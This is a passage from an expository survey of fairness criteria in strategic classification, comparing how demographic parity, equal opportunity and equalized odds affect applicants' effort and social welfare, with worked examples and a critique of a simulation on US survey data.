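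Coate and Loury also compare parity with subsidies. Paying employers to accept members of B has the same weakness as parity, because employers respond by lowering the standard. Paying accepted B applicants raises their reward for effort under any standard that already rewards it. In the running example, a bonus of slightly more than 0.25 would raise the reward under the strict standard above 0.5, so more than half of B would qualify and the firm would begin to accept unclear results. The regulator could then phase out the bonus, and B would remain at 70%. A bonus has no effect on a group from which employers accept nobody, and Coate and Loury think parity may be the only way to make progress there.

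### Equal opportunity

The firm can satisfy demographic parity by accepting people who fail the test. This does not help it satisfy equal opportunity, because everyone who fails is unqualified, so accepting them does not change the true positive rate. At the 70% equilibrium, the firm accepts every qualified member of A. Equal opportunity therefore requires it to accept every qualified member of B, which means accepting every unclear result. The firm has no reason to also accept people who fail. With the same test for both groups, B's reward rises to 0.7, and 70% of B qualifies.

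The outcome is worse if the test is less accurate for the minority. Suppose 50% of B's unqualified members get an unclear result, instead of 30%, and the rest fail. Its qualified members still pass 40% of the time and get an unclear result 60% of the time. Equal opportunity again leads the firm to accept all unclear results. Effort depends on both the true and false positive rates, but equal opportunity requires only the true positive rates to be equal. The false positive rate is now 50% in B and 30% in A. The reward for qualifying is therefore 0.5 in B and 0.7 in A, so 50% of B and 70% of A qualify.

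If the minority's test were even worse, equal opportunity could reduce effort. Suppose 80% of B's unqualified members got unclear results. Accepting everyone in B with an unclear result would raise an unqualified applicant's chance from zero to 80% and a qualified applicant's chance from 40% to 100%. The reward for qualifying, which is the gap between these chances, would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, and B's qualification rate would fall too. The firm would be patronizing B much as it does under demographic parity. In this example, equal opportunity encourages effort only if unclear results are more common among B's qualified members than among its unqualified ones.

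Acceptance can also change people directly, apart from any reward they expected beforehand. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) follows two groups over many rounds. The chance that someone is qualified in the next round depends on their group, whether they are qualified now and whether the institution accepted them. Accepted people may feel less need to stay qualified, or may gain resources that make it easier. Zhang and colleagues found that the same fairness constraint could narrow or widen the qualification gap between the groups, depending on which of these effects was stronger and on how group membership affected the observable features. Komiyama and Shimao's game includes only the expected reward, so it can't represent a firm that trains the people it accepts.

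### Equalized odds

Komiyama and Shimao prove that in every equilibrium under equalized odds, the two groups have the same qualification rate (Theorem 3). Equalized odds requires both the true and false positive rates to be the same across groups, so the reward for effort is the same too. If the groups also have the same distribution of effort costs, the same share of each finds the effort worthwhile.

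Penn and Patty prove that when one group's costs of effort are systematically higher, equal error rates bring equal qualification rates only if the same decision has different consequences for the two groups. They consider two groups whose costs follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 and 1. Some people have negative costs, meaning that they would make the effort even without a reward. If both groups faced a reward of 0.7, about 76% of the lower-cost group and 38% of the higher-cost group would qualify. Equalizing those rates without changing the test or the costs would require acceptance to be worth about 2.4 times as much to members of the higher-cost group.

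Equal rewards can still be a good policy when costs differ. In the crime model of Jung and colleagues, equal error rates help minimize crime as long as evidence of guilt works the same way in every group. Individuals can't control their group's crime rate, so considering it alongside the evidence would weaken the connection between what people do and what happens to them, even though it would make verdicts more accurate. This argument holds only if the court, unlike Komiyama and Shimao's firm, chooses its rule in advance with people's responses in mind.

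Equalized odds has another drawback when the signal is more accurate for one group. As with the credit scores, the firm has to assess everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to predict. In an extreme case given by Jung and colleagues, the signal is perfect for one group and noisy for the other, and equalized odds would force the court to make mistakes about people it could have judged correctly.

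The running example shows how this loss of information can also reduce effort. In the version where half of B's unqualified members get unclear results, the firm must accept that half in order to accept all qualified applicants, so it must also accept half of A's unqualified members. It does this by accepting two in seven of the A applicants who fail. This lenient rule is profitable at first because 67% of all applicants are qualified and the firm needs only 62.5%.

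But the rule cuts A's reward from 0.7 to 0.5. Only half of each group then qualifies, which is below 62.5%, so the firm stops accepting unclear results from anyone. The reward falls to 0.4, and only 40% of each group ends up qualified. The qualification gap is zero because the majority has lost the advantage of its better test and the minority has gained nothing. Giving up accurate information lowers profit directly, but most of the damage comes from the firm later tightening its standard.

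### The criteria compared

The following table compares the rules for this version of the example, with a 10% minority and a test that is less accurate for its members. The majority stays at 70% under every rule that allows it.

| Rule | Majority qualified | Minority qualified | Net gain per minority applicant | Firm's gain per minority applicant | Social welfare per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
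| No-constraint | 70% | 40% | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.9825 |
| Colour-blind | 70% | 50% | 0.625 | 0 | 1.021 |
| Demographic parity | 70% | 30% | 0.745 | −0.68 | 0.965 |
| Equal opportunity | 70% | 50% | 0.625 | 0 | 1.021 |
| Equalized odds | 40% | 40% | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

With no fairness constraint, 40% of the minority group, B, are qualified. A change in expectations would not help, because the firm would accept B's unclear results only if at least 62.5% of B were qualified, and accepting them would raise that share to only 50%.

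Equal opportunity ranks first because it makes the firm accept applicants with those results anyway. This would raise welfare by 0.18 per member of B even if nobody changed their behaviour, since the applicants gain 0.54 and the firm loses 0.36. The increase in effort adds another 0.205. The firm considers neither the applicants' gain nor the extra effort when it sets its own standard. The colour-blind rule has the same effect here only because the test has so few outcomes. With a finely graded score, a common cutoff would usually produce different true positive rates between groups.

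Demographic parity also leads the firm to accept B's unclear results, but then requires it to accept 40% of those who fail. Each time it does, the applicant gains 1 unit and the firm loses 2. Accepting applicants who fail also makes effort less worthwhile, so the firm has more unqualified applicants to accept. Group B's applicants do best under this rule, but social welfare per member of B is lowest, at 0.065.

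Equalized odds ranks last because it affects group A, which makes up 90% of applicants, as well as group B. It reduces welfare for each member of A from 1.065 to 0.24, while the other rules change welfare only for B.

These numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanisms, and the ranking of the criteria depends on them. If the minority's test were as accurate as the majority's, equalized odds, equal opportunity and the colour-blind rule would all allow both groups to reach 70%, with welfare of 1.065 per applicant. Equalized odds would move from last place to a tie for first, and demographic parity would rank last, with the minority at 30% and welfare of 0.965.

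Changing the firm's losses can also reverse the order of two rules. If the firm still uses the less accurate test but loses 1.5 instead of 2 on an unqualified acceptance, all the qualification rates in the table stay the same.

| Rule | Welfare, firm loses 2 | Welfare, firm loses 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 1.021 | 1.074 |
| No-constraint | 0.9825 | 1.023 |
| Demographic parity | 0.965 | 1.030 |
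| Equalized odds | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Demographic parity now ranks above the no-constraint rule, although it still lowers the minority's qualification rate from 40% to 30%. Accepting an unqualified applicant reduces total welfare by only 0.5, so the benefit of admitting additional qualified members of B outweighs the harm of admitting additional unqualified ones. The same reversal occurs for any loss between 1.2 and about 1.64.

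Komiyama and Shimao identify another way parity can raise welfare, and use it to explain a small increase in their survey-based simulation. In the running example, the firm leaves the majority's standard alone. With a finely graded signal, it would slightly raise the majority's standard and lower the minority's. If the majority's standard is so low that raising it would encourage effort, more of the majority will qualify, and this can outweigh the losses on the minority. Komiyama and Shimao expect this when the minority is very small. Coate and Loury's analysis suggests that a small minority may not be enough, because the smaller the minority, the less the firm changes the majority's standard. The gain from the majority and the loss on the minority then shrink together, and which is larger depends on how strongly the majority's effort responds to a stricter standard.

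## The comparison carried out on American survey data

The ranking of the criteria depends on how accurate the signal is for each group, how large the groups are and how much the firm loses on an unqualified applicant. Komiyama and Shimao took these values from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997 (NLSY97), in which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics follows young Americans through school and into work. They used 2,028 white and 782 Black respondents, so the minority makes up 28% of their population.

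Komiyama and Shimao imagine a company that hires from this population without seeing anyone's academic scores. A respondent with a grade average of at least 3.0, a B on the American scale, counts as qualified. The company's signal is the output of a ridge classifier, which adds up weighted features and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns. The features cover respondents' school records, attitudes, voluntary work, misbehaviour, friends and place of residence in 1997, when they were teenagers. Komiyama and Shimao trained the classifier on two-thirds of the respondents and calculated their results from the remaining third.

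The payoffs come from average incomes in 2015, when the respondents were in their early thirties. People with high grades earned $53,097 and people with lower grades $40,604, while the overall average was $46,640. If wages match productivity, as they would under perfect competition, a company that pays everyone the overall average gains $6,457 from a qualified employee and loses $6,036 on an unqualified one. It breaks even on an applicant with a 48% chance of being qualified. A job is also worth $6,036 to an applicant, which represents the difference between the company's pay and what someone could earn with minimal effort.

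The survey does not measure the cost of effort, so Komiyama and Shimao assumed that costs are uniformly distributed in both groups, from zero to the largest reward any cutoff could offer in either group. They then estimated how common each score is among qualified and unqualified people, drew the firm's and the applicants' curves, and searched for the points where the curves cross. The table shows the best equilibrium they found under each rule, in dollars per applicant. The last column is social welfare minus the firm's welfare.

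| Rule | Qualification gap | Social welfare | Firm's welfare | Applicants' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-constraint | 9.8% | 2,338.6 | 1,614.3 | 724.3 |
| Colour-blind | 8.8% | 2,304.7 | 1,596.9 | 707.8 |
| Demographic parity | 12.8% | 2,411.2 | 1,564.8 | 846.4 |
| Equalized odds | 0% | 1,412.2 | 1,004.3 | 407.9 |

The ranking by qualification gap is the reverse of the ranking by social welfare. Equalized odds has the smallest gap and the lowest social welfare, and demographic parity has the largest gap and the highest social welfare. Applicants' welfare follows the same order as social welfare, but the firm does best without a constraint and third best under demographic parity.

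Parity's lead depends on how much weight the firm's profit gets. Compared with no constraint, parity gains applicants $122 each on average and loses the firm about $50. If a dollar of profit counted for more than about $2.50 of applicants' gains, parity would rank below the no-constraint rule. Equalized odds ranks last under any weighting because it has the lowest figures for both applicants and the firm. Komiyama and Shimao do not report welfare by group, so their results do not show how much of parity's gain goes to Black applicants.

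According to the paper's introduction, all three criteria tend to lower social welfare. In its results, however, demographic parity raises welfare by 3.1%, an exception discussed in an appendix.

### Why parity came first and equalized odds last

Komiyama and Shimao attribute the gain from parity to the white majority, who had faced such a lenient standard that raising it encouraged effort. They expect this effect when the minority is very small, but the minority in their simulation is more than a quarter of the population.

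The payoffs also favour parity in a way they do not discuss. Since the company loses $6,036 on each unqualified employee and that employee gains $6,036, hiring an unqualified person has no direct effect on total welfare. The welfare formula given earlier reduces to

*W* = $12,493 × π × TP − *C*,

in which the false positive rate matters only through its effect on effort. In the running example, by contrast, parity lowered welfare because each unqualified acceptance cost the firm twice what the applicant gained.

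A modest change in the payoffs could therefore remove parity's lead. If the company's loss were 20% larger and everyone made the same decisions, each unqualified hire would lower welfare by $1,207. Six additional unqualified hires per 100 applicants would then cancel parity's $73 lead over the no-constraint rule.

Equalized odds lowered welfare by 40% because the classifier predicts the grades of white respondents better than those of Black respondents. The company was not allowed to use the extra accuracy, so it made more mistakes about white applicants, who are 72% of the population. Its profit fell by 38%.

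The less accurate signal also weakens white applicants' incentive to make an effort. When costs are uniformly distributed, a smaller reward reduces both the number of people who make the effort and the average amount they gain from it. If the reward falls by a quarter, the total gain falls by 44%, because 0.75 × 0.75 is about 0.56. That happens to match the fall in applicants' welfare in the table.

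The zero gap under equalized odds follows from Komiyama and Shimao's theorem and their assumption that both groups have the same costs, not from the survey data.

### How reliable the estimates are

Each additional qualified hire adds $12,493 to welfare before effort costs. Parity's advantage of $73 per applicant is therefore equivalent to about 6 extra qualified hires per 1,000 applicants. The results are based on roughly 940 people, so a difference of five or six people could account for this advantage. Komiyama and Shimao give no margins of error. The loss under equalized odds is equivalent to about 74 fewer qualified hires per 1,000 applicants, or 70 people in the sample, so chance is a much less likely explanation.

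Estimates for the minority are especially uncertain. If the split kept the groups' proportions, the results used only about 260 Black respondents. If, say, 30% of them had high grades, a true positive rate of 50% would be estimated from 78 people, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

Such errors grow when the simulation converts rewards into qualification rates. If the largest possible reward is 40% of the value of a job, an error of 11 points in the reward becomes an error of about 28 points in the share who qualify. Some of this error cancels in comparisons between rules, because the simulation applies each rule to the same people. But the gap is 9.8 points without a constraint and 8.8 under the colour-blind rule, and that difference is too small to mean much.

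The applicants' figures are also too low for an exact equilibrium, as the earlier check on effort costs showed. Without a constraint, qualified people alone should gain at least $755 per applicant, but the published figures leave only $724. That leaves nothing for unqualified people who get hired, yet there should be many of them, because the company uses a noisy classifier and accepts anyone with at least a 48% chance of being qualified.

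Smoothing the curves might explain a small shortfall, but not the missing gains of unqualified employees. Komiyama and Shimao's explanation for parity's success depends on white applicants facing a lenient standard, which should make those gains especially large. Either the applicants' figures or that explanation probably needs correcting. Even raising applicants' welfare under the no-constraint rule to its minimum of $755 would cut parity's lead from $73 to $42. The case against equalized odds is more secure, because the fall in profit does not depend on the applicants' figures.

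Reporting only the best equilibrium tends to favour the no-constraint rule, because it omits that rule's main danger, which is that one group gets stuck at a worse equilibrium than it could reach. In the running example with an equally accurate test for both groups, no criterion improves on the best case without a constraint, but a criterion could still raise welfare by moving a group out of the 40% equilibrium. Reporting only best cases can also make a fairness criterion look better than it is, because it omits the patronizing equilibrium whenever parity has a better one.

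One alternative is to estimate which equilibrium people are in. Moro (2003), in *The Effect Of Statistical Discrimination On Black-White Wage Inequality*, did this for the American economy with a model that allows several equilibria. He found that a switch between equilibria could not explain the decline in wage inequality.

Komiyama and Shimao set the highest cost of effort equal to the largest possible reward, which leaves out everyone who would never find the effort worthwhile. As a result, everyone in the better-predicted group qualifies at the cutoff that rewards effort most. If the population also included an equal number of people with higher costs, only half would qualify at that cutoff. The company would respond with stricter standards, and the better equilibrium might disappear. Komiyama and Shimao say their results are not very sensitive to the settings as long as several equilibria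 exist, so this change could affect them.

The simulation uses good grades as a measure of effort, but grades also reflect ability, teaching and home circumstances. It assumes that a person who makes the effort will get the kind of score that people with good grades already get. But the classifier also uses information about a teenager's friends and neighbourhood, which studying harder does not change. The real reward for effort is therefore likely to be smaller than the estimated one. If so, changing the rule would affect behaviour less, which would shrink both parity's gain and the part of equalized odds' loss that comes from reduced effort.

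The income figures have a similar problem. People with high grades earned $12,493 more than people with lower grades, but some of them would have earned more anyway. If effort accounts for only part of the difference, the simulation overstates what the company gains when someone becomes qualified.

Komiyama and Shimao use the same classifier and score distributions under every rule. But white applicants who make the effort only because of a stricter standard may have weaker school records and habits than those who were already qualified. The classifier would then miss more of them, and parity would raise welfare by less. A company that retrained its classifier on the new applicants might recover some of the loss, but it might also find that applicants had learned to improve the features the classifier uses without improving their grades.

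Komiyama and Shimao did not simulate equal opportunity. Every rule that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies equal opportunity, so from any given set of applicants the firm can earn at least as much under equal opportunity as under equalized odds. For example, it could still use its better information about white applicants to keep their false positive rate low. Changes in effort could reverse this order, but the 40% loss is not an estimate of the firm's loss under equal opportunity. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh simulated both equal opportunity and demographic parity for Black and white applicants, and they report the firm's utility and cutoffs.

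### Limiting the effort gap in census data

Equalized odds closes the qualification gap indirectly, by equalizing error rates. A regulator could instead limit the difference in effort directly. Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025), in *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, tested such a limit on the Adult census data, which Hu and Chen had used to study applicants who don't respond to the firm's rule.

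In the model, an institution sets a linear scoring rule, and people then change their features to raise their scores. These changes can be genuine improvements. People infer the rule from the scores of others in their own group because they do not see it directly, so they learn little about how it weights features that hardly vary within that group. Changing one feature can also affect others, as when more education leads to a better occupation.

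An outside party such as a regulator decides which features it wants people to improve. In the experiment these are education, occupation and type of employer. The fairness measure adds up the differences between two groups' effort on these features, and the institution must keep the total at or below a tolerance, β. If β is small, the rule must encourage nearly equal effort.

A simplified version with one feature shows why this can be harmful. Suppose the feature is schooling, each unit of schooling adds 1 to a person's true quality, and the rule rewards it with a weight *w* between 0 and 1. Effort *x* lowers a person's payoff by *x*²/2 in the first group and by *x*² in the second. People in the first group then choose effort *w*, and people in the second choose *w*/2. The gap is *w*/2, so the institution must keep *w* at or below 2β.

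| Tolerance β | Weight *w* | Effort, first group | Effort, second group | Added quality | Added quality minus effort costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the institution uses one rule for both groups, it can equalize effort only by removing everyone's incentive to make an effort, which is another case of levelling down. A separate rule for the second group, with twice the weight on schooling, would equalize effort without reducing it in the first group. A common rule that uses several features can do better than the one in the table, because the institution can shift weight towards features on which both groups respond alike.

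Efthymiou and colleagues used eight features: sex, age, whether a person comes from a Western country, marital status, years of education, type of employer, occupation and working hours. They took the true weight of each feature from a logistic regression on the data. They divided the population in three ways, by age (35 and under, or over 35), by country (Western or other) and by education (at least high school, or less). For each division, they calculated the institution's best rule as β rose from very strict values to permissive ones. They did this with equal costs, with costs twice as high in one group, and with randomly chosen costs.

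When costs were equal, social welfare rose quickly to its unconstrained level as the tolerance increased, whether the population was divided by education, age or country. Doubling one group's costs reduced welfare somewhat in all three cases. Accuracy was more sensitive, and its largest and most persistent loss came with the division by education, because a limit on differences in educational effort restricts the features that best predict the outcome. With the divisions by age and country, accuracy fell a lot only when costs differed and the tolerance was very strict.

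In a repeat of the exercise with data on credit-card clients in Taiwan, performance again recovered fairly quickly as the tolerance increased. In all three cost settings, welfare was highest when clients were divided by marital status, lower for age and lowest for education. Some of the theoretical worst-case limits on the welfare loss hardly changed with β, even where the actual loss fell fast, so an institution relying on them could greatly overestimate the welfare lost under a strict tolerance.

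Social welfare is defined differently here than in the 40% loss under equalized odds, although these results look milder. Efthymiou and colleagues add up the average true quality of people in the two groups after they have responded, without subtracting effort costs or the firm's losses. In the one-feature example, tightening β from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers added quality by 80%, but lowers added quality minus effort costs by only 64%. Leaving out effort costs can therefore make a fairness limit look more harmful than it is.

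The institution's aim also differs. In the census experiment, it chooses the rule that maximizes welfare, so a fairness constraint cannot raise welfare because it only removes options. Komiyama and Shimao's company maximizes profit, so a constraint can push it towards a rule with higher total welfare. The census experiment cannot detect such a benefit, whatever the data.

Much of the experiment also depends on assumed numbers. The census records supply the weights and the typical features of each group, but the costs and the strength of the links between features do not come from observed behaviour. With equal costs, age and sex are as easy to change in the model as education. Dividing people by education is also a problem because those who respond to the rule by finishing high school would move from one group to the other.

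### Other evidence from data

Related studies support the point that one measure cannot substitute for another. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) uses the same census data to examine the burden people bear to get a positive decision, and how it differs between groups. Moving acceptance rates towards parity reduced both accuracy and the difference in burden, but one group still bore more than the other at full parity. Experiments in *Non-linear Welfare-Aware Strategic Learning* (2024), which considers the welfare of every party, also found that higher welfare and greater fairness do not always occur together.

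Economists can also try to infer costs from what people do, instead of assuming a distribution. Hickman, in *Effort, Race Gaps and Affirmative Action*, treats American college admissions as a contest similar to an auction in which even losing bidders pay, because students exert effort before they know which college will take them. He uses auction methods to compare admission policies by students' overall achievement before college, the racial gap in that achievement, and where students end up. Like Komiyama and Shimao's comparison, his separates the level of effort from the gap in effort. But his students compete for places, so admitting one can displace another, whereas the company in the NLSY97 simulation can hire everyone it finds worth hiring.

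## How timing, beliefs and the choice among equilibria change the ranking

Komiyama and Shimao report social welfare for each rule only at its best equilibrium. But a rule can have several equilibria with different levels of welfare, so the ranking of two rules can depend on which equilibria one compares.

### Which equilibrium to report

Suppose both groups take the same three-result test, the minority makes up 10% of applicants, and the firm loses 1.5 on each unqualified applicant it accepts. The majority has settled at the equilibrium in which 70% of its members qualify. Without a constraint, the minority's qualification rate can be either 70% or 40%. Demographic parity has one stable outcome, the patronizing equilibrium, in which 30% of the minority qualifies. Under the colour-blind rule, the minority's qualification rate ends up at 70% wherever it starts, because the firm chooses a standard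 that suits the majority.

| Rule | Welfare at the best stable equilibrium | At the worst | If the minority starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-constraint | 1.110 | 1.023 | 1.023 |
| Colour-blind | 1.110 | 1.110 | 1.110 |
| Demographic parity | 1.030 | 1.030 | 1.030 |

The no-constraint rule does better than parity in the best case and slightly worse in the other two. If the firm lost 2 on each unqualified applicant it accepted, parity would come last in every column. And if the majority could also be stuck at 40%, the worst case would be 0.24 under all three rules, so a regulator could not use it to choose among them.

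The best case is most useful to a regulator who can also influence what applicants and firms expect. A regulator who lacks that influence and wants a guarantee has more reason to look at the worst case. For a change to an existing market, the figure in the last column is the relevant one, but it requires knowing where the groups are now and how they will adjust. Reporting the whole range avoids choosing among these figures but often leaves two rules unranked. Here, welfare without a constraint is between 1.023 and 1.110, and parity's 1.030 lies inside that range. Someone who thought the minority had more than about an 8% chance of reaching 70% unaided would expect higher welfare without parity. Laboratory experiments offer some evidence on which equilibrium people reach.

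The table leaves out parity's unstable equilibrium with both groups at 70%. Including it would make parity's best-case welfare 1.110, but that outcome is unlikely to last.

Choosing the best equilibrium affects the measured gap as well as welfare. When the firm can treat the groups separately, the best equilibrium puts each group at the highest rate it can sustain. Komiyama and Shimao's 9.8-point gap without a fairness constraint must therefore come from differences in how well the classifier works for each group, and it excludes the self-confirming gaps that Coate and Loury studied.

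Other models select an equilibrium by assumption. *Fairness at Equilibrium in the Labor Market* acknowledges that the feedback between individual and group reputations in its model produces several equilibria. It focuses on one by assuming that firms filling permanent jobs want to hire only workers who consistently exert high effort.

### Firms that react and firms that commit

A group can get stuck at 40% only because the firm takes applicants' effort as given. A firm that commits to a standard in advance would instead compare what it earns under each standard after applicants have responded. With the original loss of 2, it earns 0.52 per applicant in either group if it accepts unclear results and 0.16 if it accepts only passes. The firm therefore accepts unclear results from both groups, and 70% of each group qualifies, so no gap arises even though no fairness rule requires equal treatment.

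Commitment does not help if the test is less accurate for the minority. In the version where half of the minority's unqualified members get unclear results, accepting applicants with those results earns the firm nothing, while accepting only those who pass still earns 0.16. The firm therefore commits to the strict standard for the minority, whose rate stays at 40%. The table below gives social welfare per applicant. The reacting firm starts with the majority at 70% and the minority at 40%.

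| Rule | Same test, firm reacts | Same test, firm commits | Less accurate test, firm reacts | Less accurate test, firm commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-constraint | 0.983 | 1.065 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Colour-blind | 1.065 | 1.065 | 1.021 | 1.021 |
| Demographic parity | 0.965 | 1.065 | 0.965 | 0.960 |
| Equal opportunity | 1.065 | 1.065 | 1.021 | 1.021 |
| Equalized odds | 1.065 | 1.065 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

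When everyone takes the same test and the firm commits to its policy, all the criteria give the same welfare, because the firm's preferred policy already satisfies each of them. With the less accurate test, commitment leaves the ranking unchanged.

Commitment changes how parity works, even where it barely changes welfare under parity. A committed firm foresees that accepting minority applicants who fail would discourage effort, so it accepts none of them. Instead, it equalizes acceptance rates by rejecting about 6% of majority applicants with unclear results. The minority's qualification rate rises to 50%, compared with 30% in the patronizing equilibrium, and the majority's falls from 70% to 68%. Profit rises from 0.400 to 0.433 per applicant. Welfare falls slightly because the majority is nine times as large and each of its members loses a little. This fits Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's finding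 about firms that foresee applicants' responses.

A promise is harder to keep if the firm would gain by breaking it. Suppose the firm lost 5 on each unqualified applicant it accepted. It would still gain by promising to accept applicants with unclear results, earning 0.25 instead of 0.16. But once 70% of applicants had qualified, it could earn 0.28 by breaking the promise and accepting only those who passed. Applicants who expected this would not make the effort to qualify. With a loss of 2, the firm gains nothing by breaking the promise, so it only has to get applicants to believe it.

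A single large firm may be able to afford that. If it accepted unclear results from a group at 40% and nobody changed their behaviour, its profit would fall from 0.16 to 0.04 per applicant. Once applicants believed the firm would keep to this rule, profit would rise to 0.52, so the extra profit from one year would make up for three years of losses before they believed it. A national admissions system or a dominant employer could plausibly do this by publishing a standard and keeping to it.

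A small employer could not, because its own standard hardly affects what applicants expect. If an employer with 1% of the jobs accepted unclear results, the group's qualification rate would rise only from 40% to 40.3%, and the employer's profit per applicant would fall to about 0.045. Employers acting together would need a quarter of the jobs to earn as much as before. If they had more than a third, over half the group would qualify, and the remaining employers would want to accept unclear results too. It is therefore more realistic to assume that small employers react to applicants, unless a trade body or the government can coordinate them.

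Even a firm that makes no promises can be committed in practice if it changes its rule slowly. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) models both sides as learning over time and shows that the order of play depends on how often each side updates. The side that updates much less often, whether firm or applicants, in effect moves first, because the other side adjusts fully to each of its choices. In the paper's example, ride-hailing drivers move first by logging off together to create a shortage, waiting for the platform's algorithm to raise prices, and then returning.

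By this reasoning, a university that keeps its entry requirements for a decade is committed, and a lender that retrains its classifier every week is not, because applicants need more than a week to become creditworthy. But moving first only helps applicants who can act together, as the drivers did. If a group with 40% of its members qualified could choose that share jointly, it would choose 70%, because the firm would then accept members with unclear results. The low equilibrium persists because the firm does not commit to a rule and the group's members cannot coordinate.

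Zrnic and colleagues also found a setting in which both sides do better when applicants move first. The applicants in that setting change their features without becoming qualified, so the result is about gaming and does not carry over to the kind of effort considered here.

### Adjustment round by round

Liu and colleagues model rational investment as a series of rounds. In each round, the institution picks the most profitable rule for the current qualification rates, and a new set of people then decides whether to become qualified under that rule. In the running example with a loss of 2, a group's qualification rate settles after one round, at 70% if it started above 50% and at 40% if it started below.

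It matters much less when the signal is nearly perfect. Suppose some rule accepts at least a share 1 − ε of qualified people and at most a share ε of unqualified people, and the institution gains as much from a qualified acceptance as it loses on an unqualified one. Its most profitable rule then makes mistakes about no more than a share ε of all applicants. If at least a share *s* of the group is qualified and at least a share *s* is not, those mistakes can reduce the difference between the true and false positive rates by at most ε/*s*. The reward for effort is therefore at least *w*(1 − ε/*s*), where *w* is the value of acceptance. Under some further conditions on costs, Liu and colleagues prove that from any starting rate between *s* and 1 − *s*, the group ends up with a qualification rate of at least

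*G*(*w*(1 − ε/*s*)),

where *G* is the distribution of effort costs, as before.

For example, suppose acceptance is worth 0.8, costs are uniform from 0 to 1, and the starting rate is anywhere between 10% and 90%. A perfect rule would lead 80% to qualify. If the best available rule has an error rate of 1% in each direction, the theorem guarantees at least 72%, but at 5% it guarantees only 40%. The guarantee weakens quickly because a small number of errors can all fall on the rarer type of applicant. An institution could estimate ε from its own data, but it would need to know how rejected applicants would have turned out.

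The theorem applies to one group, or to several groups with a separate rule for each. With a common rule, the outcome can depend on history even if each group's own signal is perfect, as in the earlier example of two lines at an angle. Liu and colleagues find the same with a single score when a test underrates one group. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, with qualified applicants above 50 in group A and above 70 in group B, and unqualified applicants below those lines. Scores are spread evenly within each range. The groups are equally large, and the firm gains as much from accepting a qualified applicant as it loses from accepting an unqualified one. Acceptance is worth 0.5 to an applicant, and the cost of qualifying is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A cutoff of 50 leads 50% of A and 36% of B to qualify, while a cutoff of 70 leads 30% of A and 50% of B to do so. Each cutoff is the most profitable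 one for the rates it produces, so the firm tends to keep whichever it adopts first. A cutoff of about 58 would lead 42% of each group to qualify, but that equilibrium is unstable.

Separate rules solve this problem, but with noisy signals they can trap a group that a common rule would have helped. Liu and colleagues simulated this with credit scores, using cost distributions with two clusters so that one group would have several stable equilibria under separate rules. That group was Hispanic applicants when the clusters were around 0.57 and 0.74, and Asian applicants when they were around 0.57 and 0.63. In both cases, if the starting rate was too low or too high, separate rules left one of the groups with a much lower qualification rate than a common rule did. A high start can be harmful because the institution then accepts nearly everyone, qualified or not. Because the costs were chosen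 to produce this effect, the simulation shows only that separate rules can trap a group when the signals resemble real credit scores. Liu and colleagues say it should not guide policy.

They also consider subsidies that make it cheaper to become qualified, such as help with tuition. If a subsidy lowers costs throughout a group, there is always an equilibrium with a higher qualification rate than before, however noisy the signal, but the group may not reach it.

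The simulation varied the average cost for Black applicants and kept it at 0.6 for everyone else. Lower costs raised the Black qualification rate under both common and separate rules, although large subsidies reduced the rates of other groups. But below an average cost of 0.35, further subsidy lowered the Black rate. At 0.30 under separate rules, the process cycled instead of settling, and the reported rate is an average over that cycle.

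In the running example, a short subsidy, like the bonus for accepted applicants described earlier, can be enough to move a group from 40% qualified to 70%. Paying slightly more than 0.1 to every member who made the effort would lead more than half to qualify, which would start the move. Per 100 members, the subsidy would have a one-time cost of about 5 units, and welfare would then be 82.5 units higher in every later round.

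If the test is less accurate for the group, the subsidy has to continue, because the lenient standard alone cannot bring the group to the 62.5% that the firm requires. The government would have to pay at least 0.225 at first, then at least 0.125 for as long as it wanted to keep the lenient standard.

### Temporary parity at the entry stage

Parity can be a temporary measure in the two-stage labour market described earlier. In *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (2018), firms fill temporary jobs, such as traineeships, based on how much each worker has invested in education, and permanent jobs based on workers' past results. Both groups of workers have the same range of ability, but investing is harder for the group with the worse reputation because its members have less access to resources and contacts.

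Firms meet parity in the temporary jobs by setting a lower investment threshold for the disadvantaged group, so the people they hire from each group have the same range of ability. As the disadvantaged group's reputation improves, the gap between the groups shrinks in every round, and they converge on a single stable state from any starting point. By then, firms would hire equal shares of both groups even without the parity requirement.

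Like the second stage, firms' direct observation of investment prevents a patronizing equilibrium in the model. Firms can see whether an applicant has reached the threshold, so nobody gets in without reaching it, even if it is low.

The welfare result holds in fewer cases than the equality result. In the equal state, everyone is at least as well off as under group-blind or discriminatory hiring, provided that firms want more good permanent workers than they can find. Otherwise, additional good workers lower the wage, which hurts those who already have jobs.

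The argument also seems to leave out a loss to some less able members of the favoured group, whom parity keeps out of the temporary jobs. In the proof, they are no worse off, because firms would not have hired them for permanent jobs anyway. But they would have earned the skilled wage while the temporary job lasted.

This comparison is between two long-run states, so it leaves out what happens before they are reached. In *Bias and Diversity II*, the notes of a talk on the same model, Hu (2017) acknowledges that there are "surely losses of various kinds" before the groups become equal. She leaves open how long equality takes to reach and whether subsidies would work better, and she accepts that the whole burden falls on firms that hire at the entry stage.

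As a rough calculation, suppose temporary parity lowered welfare by 0.175 a year for each member of the minority, as the patronizing equilibrium does in the running example, and then raised it permanently to 0.825 above its original level. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the policy would be worthwhile if the transition took less than about 36 years. The transition could take longer than that, because each round in a model of group reputation may represent a generation of workers.

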